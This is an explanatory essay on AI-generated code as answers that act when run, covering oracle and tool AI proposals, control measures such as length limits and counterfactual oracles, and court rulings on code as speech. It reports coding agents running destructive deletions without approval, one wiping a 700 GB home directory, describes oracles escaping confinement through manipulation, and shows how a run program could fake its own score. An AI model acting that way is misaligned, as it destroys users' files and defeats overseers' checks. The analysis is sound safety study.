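# AI-generated code as an answer that acts when it is run

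## What an executable answer is and what an oracle was meant to be

AI systems now often answer questions with code. Someone asks how to rename a thousand photographs or set up a web server, and the reply is a program, a command or a file of settings. An executable answer is one that a machine can carry out as it stands. Such answers matter for AI safety because researchers long proposed confining a powerful AI to answering questions, so that people would decide what to do with the answers. An executable answer has effects as soon as someone runs it, even if no one has understood it.

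Suppose a person with a full disk asks an AI how to free some space. The AI may advise the person to stop any running jobs and then delete the hidden folder where programs keep copies of things they can fetch again. It may instead give a command, `rm -r ~/.cache`, which deletes the folder once the person pastes it into a terminal and presses Enter. Or, if the AI is an agent, a system that carries out steps itself, it runs the command and reports the result.

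Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Home directory full*, a help page for users of the university's computing cluster, gives both the advice and the command. Someone who follows the advice by hand has to find the folder and will probably see what is in it, while someone who pastes the command can skip that and need not know what a cache is or that `rm` means "remove". A developer's blog post, *Using Claude to free 200GB from a full disk* (2026), gives an example of the agent. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, surveyed the disk and listed what it would delete and why. The developer read and approved the list, and the agent then deleted the files step by step, reducing disk use from 487 GB to 274 GB.

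The most important part of the definition is "as it stands". An executable answer works without anyone having to translate it, fill in its gaps or understand its purpose. The command on the Harvard page deletes nothing because a browser only displays it. Entering the same fourteen characters in a terminal empties a folder, because the terminal passes them to a program that executes them.

### What makes text act

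A program that reads instructions in a programming language and carries them out one after another is called an interpreter. A shell is the interpreter through which people give commands to an operating system. According to GNU's *What is a shell?*, a page from the manual for the widely used shell Bash, a shell can take commands from the keyboard, a file or a string of text. A file of commands is called a script, and it becomes a command itself, with the same status as those that came with the system. The shell runs text the same way whether a person, a website or an AI supplied it.

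Before running a command, a shell replaces the tilde, `~`, with the path to the user's home directory, the folder that holds nearly all of that person's own files. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, recorded a case in which the agent Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` and deleted most of what was on a user's Mac. The first three items are folders with ordinary project names, and the fourth is the whole home directory. The letters `-rf` make `rm` delete folders and everything in them without confirmation. Without its last six characters, `.cache`, the Harvard command would also target the entire home directory. A reader who does not know what a tilde stands for cannot tell that the original command clears only a cache, while the shortened one would delete nearly all of the user's own files.

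Some executable answers contain no steps. A configuration file, for example, is a list of settings that another program reads and applies, such as which folders to back up or who may log in. The developer with the full disk suggested an entry for the settings of cron, a program that starts jobs at fixed times. The entry begins with `0 2 * * 0`, which means two o'clock every Sunday morning, followed by a command that deletes unused data. Once someone adds that line, cron runs the command every week without anyone having to be present or decide again.

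How much damage a script can do depends on its permissions, meaning what the operating system allows it to read, change or delete. The system checks whose account the script is running under, not what the script is for. On Linux, according to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a newly created process (a running program) inherits copies of the user and group identities of the process that created it, and those identities determine which files it may open. A script therefore normally starts with all its user's permissions. A script meant to tidy one folder can still read the user's letters and delete the family photographs. This is convenient, since few people would want to list the permitted files every time they typed a command, but it means a small mistake can damage any file the user is allowed to change or delete.

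The opposite rule is least privilege, under which a program or account gets only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the standard reference. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, applies the rule to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes a script that an AI wrote and a person started. Under least privilege, a cleanup script could delete files only inside the cache folder. The developer's Mac had one protection of this sort, which did not depend on anyone reading a command before it ran. Apple's system blocked the deletion of 14 GB of old simulator files even when the developer used `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's rights.

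### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Proposals to confine AI to answering questions predate today's chatbots and were meant for far more powerful systems. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, describes two other types. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing goals that may be long-range. Bostrom also considered a genie with a preview, which would describe what it was about to do before doing it. The list that the developer approved before the disk cleanup was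 such a preview.

The idea of tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces it to a discussion that Karnofsky published in July 2011. He later made it part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and the passage is available as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore the result.

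Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool, which has no goals to restrain, from an oracle, which the literature of the time described as a confined AI with goals of its own.

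For safety, though, oracles and tools rely on the same idea, that an answer changes nothing else until a person reads it, judges it and acts on it. A genie with a preview keeps a weaker version of this check, in which the person can still refuse, and a sovereign has no such check. In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder define a related idea, the "prescript", as a rule that people must follow before they get access to something, meant to leave room for human judgment about whether they need it. The oracle proposal extends that judgment from single files to everything an AI might bring about. People have long disputed whether this would work against a very capable AI, but both sides have to explain what the person reviewing the answers does.

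A person may do very little with an executable answer before it takes effect. In discussing genies, Bostrom remarks that anyone who plans to lock one up physically might do better to deny it access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. A blueprint for a house goes to builders, who have to read it and will object if the stairs lead nowhere. A program is also a blueprint, but an interpreter carries it out, and will carry out even a bad plan unless it hits a problem such as a syntax error, a missing file or a refused permission.

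Karnofsky's tool has a similar gap. A bare shell command shows the recommended action but leaves out the rest of the summary, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. The AI may write those out too, but the command works even if the user skips them. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* joked about this in mock code. In the joke, the tool looks for the best route to peace on earth and reports it as an invitation to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left.

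### Where the category ends

A machine can carry out an executable answer even if no person understands it. A recipe is also a list of steps, but it is not executable in this sense, because a cook must understand phrases such as "season to taste" or "until golden" to follow them. A cook would also notice a dangerous ingredient such as bleach.

A spreadsheet formula qualifies by that test. It needs an open workbook, some data and a press of the Enter key, and from then on it recalculates whenever the data change. It usually affects only a number in a cell, and any harm comes later, when somebody relies on that number. A database query, a line of text that retrieves or alters records, needs a connection to the database and an account with the right permissions. In SQL, the most common query language, `SELECT * FROM customers` displays a customer list and `DELETE FROM customers` empties it.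 The two lines look equally harmless to someone who has never seen SQL. The deletion fails if the account has read-only access.

Physical products take longer. A design file for a 3D printer usually describes only a shape. Software has to slice the shape into layers and turn the layers into movements of the print head, which produces a file the printer can execute. Someone still has to load the plastic, start the job and lift out the object. Printing may take hours, which leaves plenty of time to stop the machine.

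A DNA sequence is harder to classify as executable or not. It is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a synthesis machine can build the molecule directly from that string. But the machine normally belongs to a company that needs an order and a payment, and many such companies check the sequence and the customer before they accept. The molecule then has to reach a laboratory, where it stays inert until someone puts it into a cell or some other system that can use it. So the synthesiser can execute the sequence, but several people in different organisations must act before the text can affect a living thing. For an answer like this, it is more useful to ask which human steps remain and whether the people who take them can tell what the text will do than to argue over whether it counts as executable. Commands, scripts, queries and configuration files are the clear cases because often the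 only remaining step is to start them.

### Four questions

A second attempt at disk cleaning went much worse than the first. In *Bad news* (August 2026), the developer Guillemot described asking Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to stop AI agents from filling the disk with temporary files. Each agent was to get its own disposable part of `/tmp`, the standard folder for such files. When Guillemot told the model that one of the resulting scripts was too complicated, it began an unrequested review of its own design. During the review, a safety filter switched the work to older models. One of them, Opus 4.8, pointed out that deleting through a link in `/tmp` might remove files elsewhere. It wrote a new script with a safeguard meant to prevent deletions outside `/tmp`, and tested it by aiming the script at the home directory. The safeguard failed, and the temporary files in `/tmp` were left in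 place. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026), the test deleted 700 GB, including a week's work.

Four questions separate this case from the successful cleanup, and they apply to any executable answer.

1. Who read the code, and could that person understand it? The developer in the successful cleanup read a plan, which is a description of commands and can differ from the commands themselves, but knew the subject well enough to judge it. Guillemot had looked at an earlier script. The account mentions no human reader for the one that did the damage.

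2. Who decided to run it? In the successful cleanup the developer gave explicit approval before any deletion. Guillemot had asked for a safer way to handle temporary files, and the agent launched the test on its own.

3. With what permissions did it run? Both agents could delete their users' own files. Had the failed script been allowed to touch only `/tmp`, the operating system would have blocked the test and the home directory would still be there.

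4. Could its effects be undone? Much of what the first developer deleted was easy to rebuild, such as Python environments that one command reinstalls, though the Docker volumes (storage areas that often hold databases) were not in that class. Guillemot had copies of many files on the code-hosting site GitHub, and another AI agent, Codex, pieced others together from fragments on the disk. A photographer in Greece had no such luck with Google's coding agent Antigravity. As The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) has it, the agent wiped the photographer's D drive and bypassed the Recycle Bin, which left nothing to restore.

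## Asking an oracle for a program

The people who proposed oracles expected some answers to be dangerous, and they drew up rules for asking. *Thinking inside the box* would give the AI no manipulators, such as robot arms, and would let it send only a little information at a time. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also prefer questions with answers that people can check and understand, and whose consequences they can reverse if the answers turn out to be wrong.

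"How big is my cache folder?" is an easy case because the user can look up the size, everybody understands a number of gigabytes, and a wrong number changes nothing on the disk. "Write a script that frees 50 GB" is harder. The oracle has no manipulators, but it doesn't need any because the user's computer will do the deleting. The script is also short enough to get through most throttles.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw part of this problem when they remarked that limits on an AI's effects on the outside world do not cover the content of its answers. For example, designers can cut an oracle off from the internet, but it can still write a program that uses the internet when someone runs it on another machine.

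*Superintelligence 15* summarises Bostrom's advice to ask for blueprints instead of actions. The advice relies on people inspecting the blueprint before they use it. He thought the speed gained by skipping the human step was hardly worth the loss of confinement.

Bostrom also held that each type of AI could more or less substitute for the others. Someone who wants a genie but has only an oracle can ask for the easiest way to get a command carried out. The oracle might reply with step-by-step instructions or even, Bostrom adds, the source code for a genie. He concluded that the types differ in the precautions people can take with them but hardly at all in what they could bring about. An oracle's main advantage is that people can keep it in a box. But the source code for a genie leaves the box as an ordinary answer, and whoever runs it has an unconfined genie.

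### The argument in steps

The case against relying on oracles for code goes as follows.

1. An oracle affects the world only through its answers.
2. Its answers are safe because people judge them before acting on them.
3. Once a program runs, its effect does not depend on anyone having understood it.
4. People run programs that they have not judged.
5. So restricting an AI to answering questions does not bound the effects of its executable answers.

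By definition, an oracle acts only through its answers and a program works without being understood. The argument therefore depends on what people do. The disk-cleaning accidents show that code can run without anyone having checked it, and researchers have since studied how common this is. The conclusion would matter much less if everyone read every script closely, but the safety would then come from the reading.

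The permissions of the account that runs a script limit what the script can do, but they would limit it equally if an agent ran it from that account. Restricting the AI to answers adds only a pause in which somebody can look at the script before running it, so the safety of an oracle that gives executable answers depends on what people do during that pause.

### Refusing the answer

The obvious reply is that the user can refuse, just as Karnofsky's driver can ignore the route on the screen. Karnofsky had already defended this point in a published email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn thought that even a well-behaved oracle was unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that asks it what to do and then does it. His example was a loop that keeps asking which data to send over the internet to minimise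 the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless the owner connects the car to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He expected people to be very confident that software was safe before connecting it to something that acts.

Karnofsky was right that being able to refuse is valuable. Someone who sees `rm -rf ~` and knows what it means can decline to run it and keep their files, whereas nobody gets that chance with a sovereign. However, his prediction about hooking things up has not held up well for code. Connecting a navigation program to a car is a large engineering project, but connecting a language model to a shell takes only a few lines of code, since the model produces text and the shell accepts it. People are also tempted to do it because copying commands between windows is dull. A coding agent such as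 Claude Code is essentially Tallinn's master program. It prompts the model for a command, runs it, returns the output and repeats.

Karnofsky's critique allowed for human review to be relaxed gradually. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records his suggestion that an AI which proposes ways of collecting more data could skip particular review steps after experience had shown that those steps worked. This is sensible for a narrow, repetitive task, but shell commands vary more. A user who has approved fifty harmless commands has some reason to trust the source, but still can't tell from them what the next one will delete.

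Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory without showing a pop-up, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Designers bring in a human when the human's advice is worth the cost and delay, which it usually is not.

Yudkowsky's other argument was about explaining a tool's recommendations. In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky had sketched his planner as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each one and ends with the line `report($leading_action)`. Yudkowsky thought this last line made a very hard problem look simple. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Likewise, an AI might propose a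 DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but people could not confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

Karnofsky replied that good interfaces often solve this problem in ordinary software. Yudkowsky noted that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms. He doubted that anyone could say why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky suspected its engineers had good ways of finding out, but he called this an intuition he might look into.

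Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) comes closest to the case of code. He expected that a powerful tool's best plan would rarely have a recognisable label such as "cure all diseases". It would more likely be an instruction to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or, most likely of all, type a sequence of commands. The user would have to rely on the AI's own summary of what the commands do, so Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem.

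He also noticed that a plan is less likely to succeed if people can interrupt it. If a plan starts by killing Abdul and then Beatrice, people will stop following it long before the end, however well the AI has disguised it. A tool that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore rank plans higher if nobody can stop them, or if nobody wants to until it is too late. A deletion script can succeed without any disguise, because it can finish before the user notices that anything is wrong.

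One commenter objected that Armstrong was assuming an opaque AI, when people can inspect the workings of many systems. But inspection may help little. For example, a user who does not know shell notation cannot understand a command even though every character is on the screen. *Superintelligence 15* raises a related problem with previews. The AI has to choose which details to mention, and it cannot warn the user about a detail it wrongly believes the user would not mind.

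Yudkowsky wrote that anyone choosing between a planning oracle and an agent would need to understand, on a technical level, what sending the plans through a human accomplishes. He said he had thought a lot about what is gained, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating this precisely.

Suppose one in every hundred shell commands an AI proposes is harmful. If a user rejects 90% of the harmful commands and 5% of the harmless ones, about one in 940 of the commands they run is harmful. If a user can't tell them apart and rejects 5% of each, one in a hundred of the commands they run is still harmful. This user is rejecting commands at random, and would do as well by asking the AI for fewer of them.

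### True answers and working programs

A deeper objection is that the danger depends on how the AI selects its outputs, not on the channel. People have little to fear from an AI that gives an answer because it is true, but if the AI chooses an answer for what will happen once someone reads it, even a sentence of plain English may be dangerous. Karnofsky meant his tool to be the first kind. It has no instruction to maximise anything, so he saw no reason for it to deceive its user.

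Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think about a question. Karnofsky found this vague and said it ignored how modern software works. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the point without mentioning an AI's desires. It imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth claims that most plans near the top involve gathering resources and power, and that most of these do so in ways hostile to human values. Human values are complicated, so only a small share of the effective plans will respect them. An oracle that merely prints plans from this list has the same problem as an agent that carries them out, and a user could inspect a hundred plans and reject them all.

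A commenter made the good point that the argument keeps its structure if one replaces "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs win without seizing power. Anyone making the argument must therefore explain how hard a task has to be before the danger begins. Another commenter conceded that nobody knows the exact threshold.

The objection is right that selection matters, but that counts against executable answers. Nobody can select the command `rm -r ~/.cache` for being true, because, unlike the statement "The cache folder holds 12 GB", it is neither true nor false. A developer can train an AI to write programs that resemble what good programmers write, or programs that work when run. Training on whether programs work selects for consequences, even if the only consequence measured is a passed test. Bostrom warned that a user who follows an oracle's plan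 may get a result that meets the stated goal in a disastrous way, just as if the AI had carried out the plan itself. A script that frees 50 GB by deleting the family's photographs is a small example.

Even an AI with perfect intentions makes mistakes, and the harm they do depends heavily on whether its answer is a statement or a program. If an oracle wrongly predicts that a folder contains only temporary files, the user has only read a false sentence, but a script built on the same mistake deletes the files when it is run. In Guillemot's account, Opus 4.8 wrote a safeguard that failed, and nothing suggests that it was trying to delete the home directory.

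### Programs that the rules exclude

A defender of the 2012 rules can answer that the rules already cover these cases, because people should not ask for a script that nobody can check, understand or reverse. Under this reading, anyone who follows the rules will avoid most of the accidents described so far. But the safety then comes from restricting the people who ask, and they would be just as safe if they took the same care with scripts from an agent, a colleague or a website.

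A rule against answers that the user does not understand would also exclude a large part of what people now want from AI. People often ask for a program because they could not have written it themselves, and many of them cannot read it either.

It is also unclear what counts as checking a program, because a program can return the right answer and still do something harmful. Bostrom recommended asking an untrusted oracle for things that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs. If someone asks for the factors of 391 and the oracle replies "17 and 23", multiplying the two numbers is a complete check. If the oracle instead supplies a program that prints 17 and 23, the same multiplication shows that the printed numbers are right, but the program may also have copied the user's passwords while it was running.

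When checking every answer would take too much work, Bostrom suggested verifying a random sample and trusting the rest if the sample contains no errors. He noted that a dishonest oracle might answer correctly only where it thinks people are able to check. Even if the oracle is honest, sampling can miss errors. If a team examines 100 randomly chosen scripts and finds nothing wrong, the share of faulty ones could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 30 in a thousand scripts. That rate may be acceptable for scripts that rename photographs, but it is alarming for scripts that delete backups. A sandbox or a proof about the program's behaviour can replace some of the checking, and both constrain the program wherever it came from.

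### Prose that acts

Prose can also lead people to do terrible things, so it is fair to ask why code deserves separate treatment. Writers on oracles have never regarded prose as harmless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the box itself is perfect and observe that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. It could feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its supervisors, or give answers whose indirect effects eventually lead to its release. They also mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often.

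Persuasive answers can also act, but executable ones require much less from the AI. A persuasive message has to change what somebody believes, and it may fail if the reader is stubborn, or takes a day to think and asks a friend. A command does the same thing whoever runs it, given the same files and permissions. Armstrong and his colleagues worried about a machine clever enough to outwit its supervisors, but a very weak system can produce a deletion command, and so can a good one by mistake.

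The two channels also work together, because the prose that accompanies a command can persuade a user to run it. A sentence like "this should fix the error" is often enough, since getting someone to run a command takes less persuasion than getting them to release an AI or change their politics.

### A length limit for a shell

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that are meant to stay safe under very pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of the answers it could give would lead to its escape. They have in mind people reading the oracle's answers. The applications to code below extend their reasoning and are not their own claims.

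A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of allowed answers, which in the extreme case contains just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, its designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that. Nobody knows this length for a human reader, because it depends on how few words a superintelligence would need to manipulate someone, and no one has observed a superintelligence.

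For a shell, a safe limit must be below 64 bits, and probably far below, because the command `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory, has only eight characters at eight bits each. In Bash, the two characters `>a` are enough to empty a file named `a`, if there is one. Even the yes-or-no oracle can give an answer that acts when run, because on Linux and macOS `yes` is a command that prints the letter y repeatedly until someone stops it.

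A low length limit would rule out most useful commands. The harmless `rm -r ~/.cache` has fourteen characters, six more than the command that deletes everything, because it has to specify which folder to delete. Any limit that allows the safe command therefore allows the disastrous one too.

A fixed list of commands works better than a limit on length. An administrator could approve sixteen commands in advance and let the oracle pick one, so its answer would need only four bits. Such an oracle could be useful for routine maintenance, although it would no longer be writing programs.

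Even then, the commands may be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer, when people are confident only that messages of up to five bits are safe. People could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. But the halves may be harmful together even if each is harmless alone, and the oracles could collude if people cannot verify the first half before they request the second.

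In a shell, this can happen without any collusion. `cd ~` moves to the home directory and changes no files. `rm -rf *` deletes the visible contents of the current folder, which is reasonable in a folder of temporary files. An administrator might approve each command separately, but if they run in that order, they delete nearly all the user's files. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying each answer and settling its reward before asking for the next. For commands, the person checking would also have to know which folder the shell is in.

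### Scoring a program that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the motive for manipulation. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the true outcome, compares this with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The random hiding is called an erasure. The reward is

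R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity that people want to predict, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. A simple example is −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error.

The oracle is rewarded only when no one reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to report what it expects F to be if no one reads the answer.

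Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, a company's profit depends only on its place in the list. If the public sees it, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6, and for which the network predicts 6, therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. As training went on, the network's error after erasures fell to zero. Its error for public predictions did not, because it had learned to forecast a world in which no one had heard the forecast. (A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true in this case, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.)

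The design depends on the assumption that the answer has no influence on F during an erasure. This is reasonable for a forecast, because an automatic scorer stores a number, and a stored number does not change a company's profits. Armstrong and O'Rourke add the condition that the oracle must not be able to manipulate the scorer.

Suppose the answer is a program. The scorer usually tests whether a program works by running it. No human reads the answer during an erasure, but running it lets it act on the world, which the erasure was supposed to prevent. If the program runs with the scorer's permissions, it may be able to change the recorded score. An oracle rewarded only after erasures would then have a strong incentive to write a program that records full marks, whether or not it also does what the user asked.

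The paper's example of a medical question is similar in that asking whether a treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody really tries the treatment. But that trial tests the treatment, and the oracle's "yes" stays in a file and does nothing to the patients. When the answer is a program, the trial tests the oracle's own output.

A scorer could compare the program with a correct one without running it, but people would then need to have the correct program already. The scorer could instead run the program on an isolated machine, where it couldn't change its own score as long as the isolation holds. The oracle would then learn to write programs that score well on that machine. If the test disk contains only junk, a script that deletes everything will free 50 GB and get full marks, but the same script will delete the photographs on a user's disk.

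## How courts have separated what code says from what it does

Since the 1990s, US judges have had to decide whether a program is more like an answer or an action. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction but leaves officials much freer to regulate conduct. When officials tried to control who could publish or sell certain programs, the publishers argued that code is speech. The resulting rulings concern what a government may restrict, and a program that counts as speech can still wipe a disk. But to reach those rulings, the judges had to examine what a person does after receiving a text and before it takes effect.

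### Encryption code on paper and on disk

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations, in two C programs, and in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. The State Department treated Snuffle as a munition and required a licence to "export" any of these, though it later exempted the paper. Under the rules that followed, people could export encryption code printed in a book without a licence but needed one for the same code on a floppy disk.

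The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court one level below the Supreme Court, ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The government had argued that source code, the text a programmer writes, differs from a blueprint or recipe because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't use it until another program, a compiler, has translated it. She found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as economists use graphs. The code Bernstein had submitted to the State Department lacked a component and could not encrypt anything.

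She also rejected the idea that "one drop" of functionality could remove the protection given to speech. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, she reasoned, and on that view the government could then require a licence to talk. But her holding was narrow, and she added that much software is surely not expressive.

Fletcher's point about compilers is weak for shell scripts, because the shell runs the same text that a person would read. Judge Thomas Nelson's dissent fits today's users of generated code better. He wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in discussing the code, and that only a few could say what a single line would make a computer do.

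The court later withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back in April 2000.

That same month another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, took up the question in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000). Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said the electronic version would need a licence. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. What the code does would matter later, when the lower court weighed the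 government's reasons for restricting it.

Both professors' readers could understand the code, which made it easy to see as expression. Neither court had to consider someone who runs a program but can't read it.

### The buyer as a conduit

The closest legal parallel to a person who runs unread code is a case in which people, rather than computers, carried out a program's instructions. From 1989 a company called AVCO sold a currency-trading system called Recurrence, whose later versions were software. Customers entered market prices into a computer, and the program signaled when to buy or sell futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now. In its advertisements, AVCO told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and said they needed a "lack of ego". The business took in more than four million dollars, while customers who followed the signals lost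 substantial amounts.

Recurrence was an oracle in form, because it displayed its answers as trading signals and a human had to call the broker. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, sued AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli, for fraud and for failing to register as trading advisors. Vartuli argued that the signals were protected speech, so the government could not require him to register before publishing them.

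In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit ruled against Vartuli on this point. Judge Robert Sack asked whether the words worked through the recipient's mind or will, and concluded that AVCO had designed the signals to produce action without either, as if the customer were an automaton. The system used words as triggers and a human being as a conduit, and Sack saw no relevant First Amendment difference between it and a program that placed the trades electronically.

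The test depends on how people sell and use a text, so the same signal can be protected speech in one case and not in another. Sack accepted that some buyers had used Recurrence as a source of advice, and that its signals to them might well be protected speech. He therefore told the lower court to limit its registration order to automatic trading systems. He also warned against extending the reasoning carelessly, since doctors, officers and restaurant customers all give instructions. A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), publishers who offered information, analysis and advice through trading books, websites and software had won their own challenge to the registration rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

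### A recipe and a mouse click

In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS on its website. DeCSS removed the encryption that film studios put on DVDs. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools, and a trial judge ordered him to take the program down and stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. On appeal, Corley argued that code is like a blueprint for an engineer or a recipe for a cook. A group of computer scientists supporting him said code was "as passive as a cake recipe" until a human intervenes.

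The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001) agreed that code can be speech. Judge Jon Newman noted that programmers learn from reading code, and that some can read even object code, the ones and zeros that a compiler produces. But he rejected the comparison with recipes. A recipe achieves nothing until a person understands it, makes decisions and acts, whereas running a program may take only "a single click of a mouse". Code therefore has both a speech component and a functional one, and the government can regulate its function under a less demanding standard than it must meet to censor an opinion. The order against Corley stood because it targeted the program's ability to unlock. Newman compared it to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

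Newman wrote that a programmer's communication with a computer never has First Amendment protection, communication with a program's user may or may not have it, and communication with another programmer can. He treated *Vartuli* as a rare case in which the user's mental faculties played no part. In a footnote he noted that programs could already turn English descriptions into source code, though they were "still apparently rudimentary". He expected that computers would increasingly be able to execute instructions written for humans. With today's coding agents, a sentence of ordinary English can start a deletion, so a text's form is now a poor guide to whether it is speech or a command.

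### Files for printed guns

The most recent appeals ruling on the question gives code less automatic protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that can program a printer to produce a firearm, except to licensed manufacturers. The company said its files were information and did not execute themselves.

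In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A court has to look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what, if anything, the code communicates. Defense Distributed had listed file formats without explaining any of this, so the judges upheld the dismissal of its case and did not decide whether gun files are speech.

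Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because writing a score, unlike writing code, cannot by itself make something purely inexpressive happen. She also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of a kick very well but is still a kick. She thought aeronautical charts were a better comparison, since courts have treated them as products, like a compass, because pilots rely on them rather than debate them.

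In August 2026, the company asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something or requires further evidence of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026).

### Pasting a command unread

Suppose a user whose disk is full pastes a command from a chatbot into a terminal without being able to read it. Under the *Vartuli* test, the user looks much like a Recurrence customer, because the user's understanding has no effect on what the command does.

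In one respect, a user who runs AI-generated code contributes even less than a Recurrence customer did. A customer who saw "buy" might not have known why it was a good time to buy, but knew that calling the broker would commit money and could refuse if the sum was too large. A user who cannot read `rm -rf ~` doesn't know that running it will delete their home directory.

The comparison is weaker on the seller's side. AVCO told customers not to think, while a chatbot may explain its command, warn about it and answer questions. If the user reads the explanation and relies on it to decide, their mind has intervened, although they have judged only the AI's description of the command.

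Courts have given little weight to a user's choice to run code. The user here wanted disk space, decided to trust this AI and pressed Enter, so they made a choice even if they didn't understand the code. Recurrence customers had likewise chosen to pay up to $4,500 for the system, and many of them called a broker for each trade, yet Sack still described them as conduits. In the DVD case, Newman also held that a "momentary intercession of human action" does not turn code into a recipe.

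The trial judge in that case, Lewis Kaplan, had considered a stronger version of the objection, that a program causes no harm until somebody uses it. He answered that because so many people will bypass security when they can, the only rational assumption was that someone would use DeCSS. Use is even easier to predict for a generated command, since the user normally asks for it in order to run it.

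The objection is stronger when the issue is blame. People are often bound by contracts they signed without reading, because they chose to sign. A user who runs a script without reading it may likewise bear some responsibility for the result. But that choice does not provide the check that the oracle proposals relied on. Surveys and experiments can measure how often people run code without reading it.

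### Who answers for the damage

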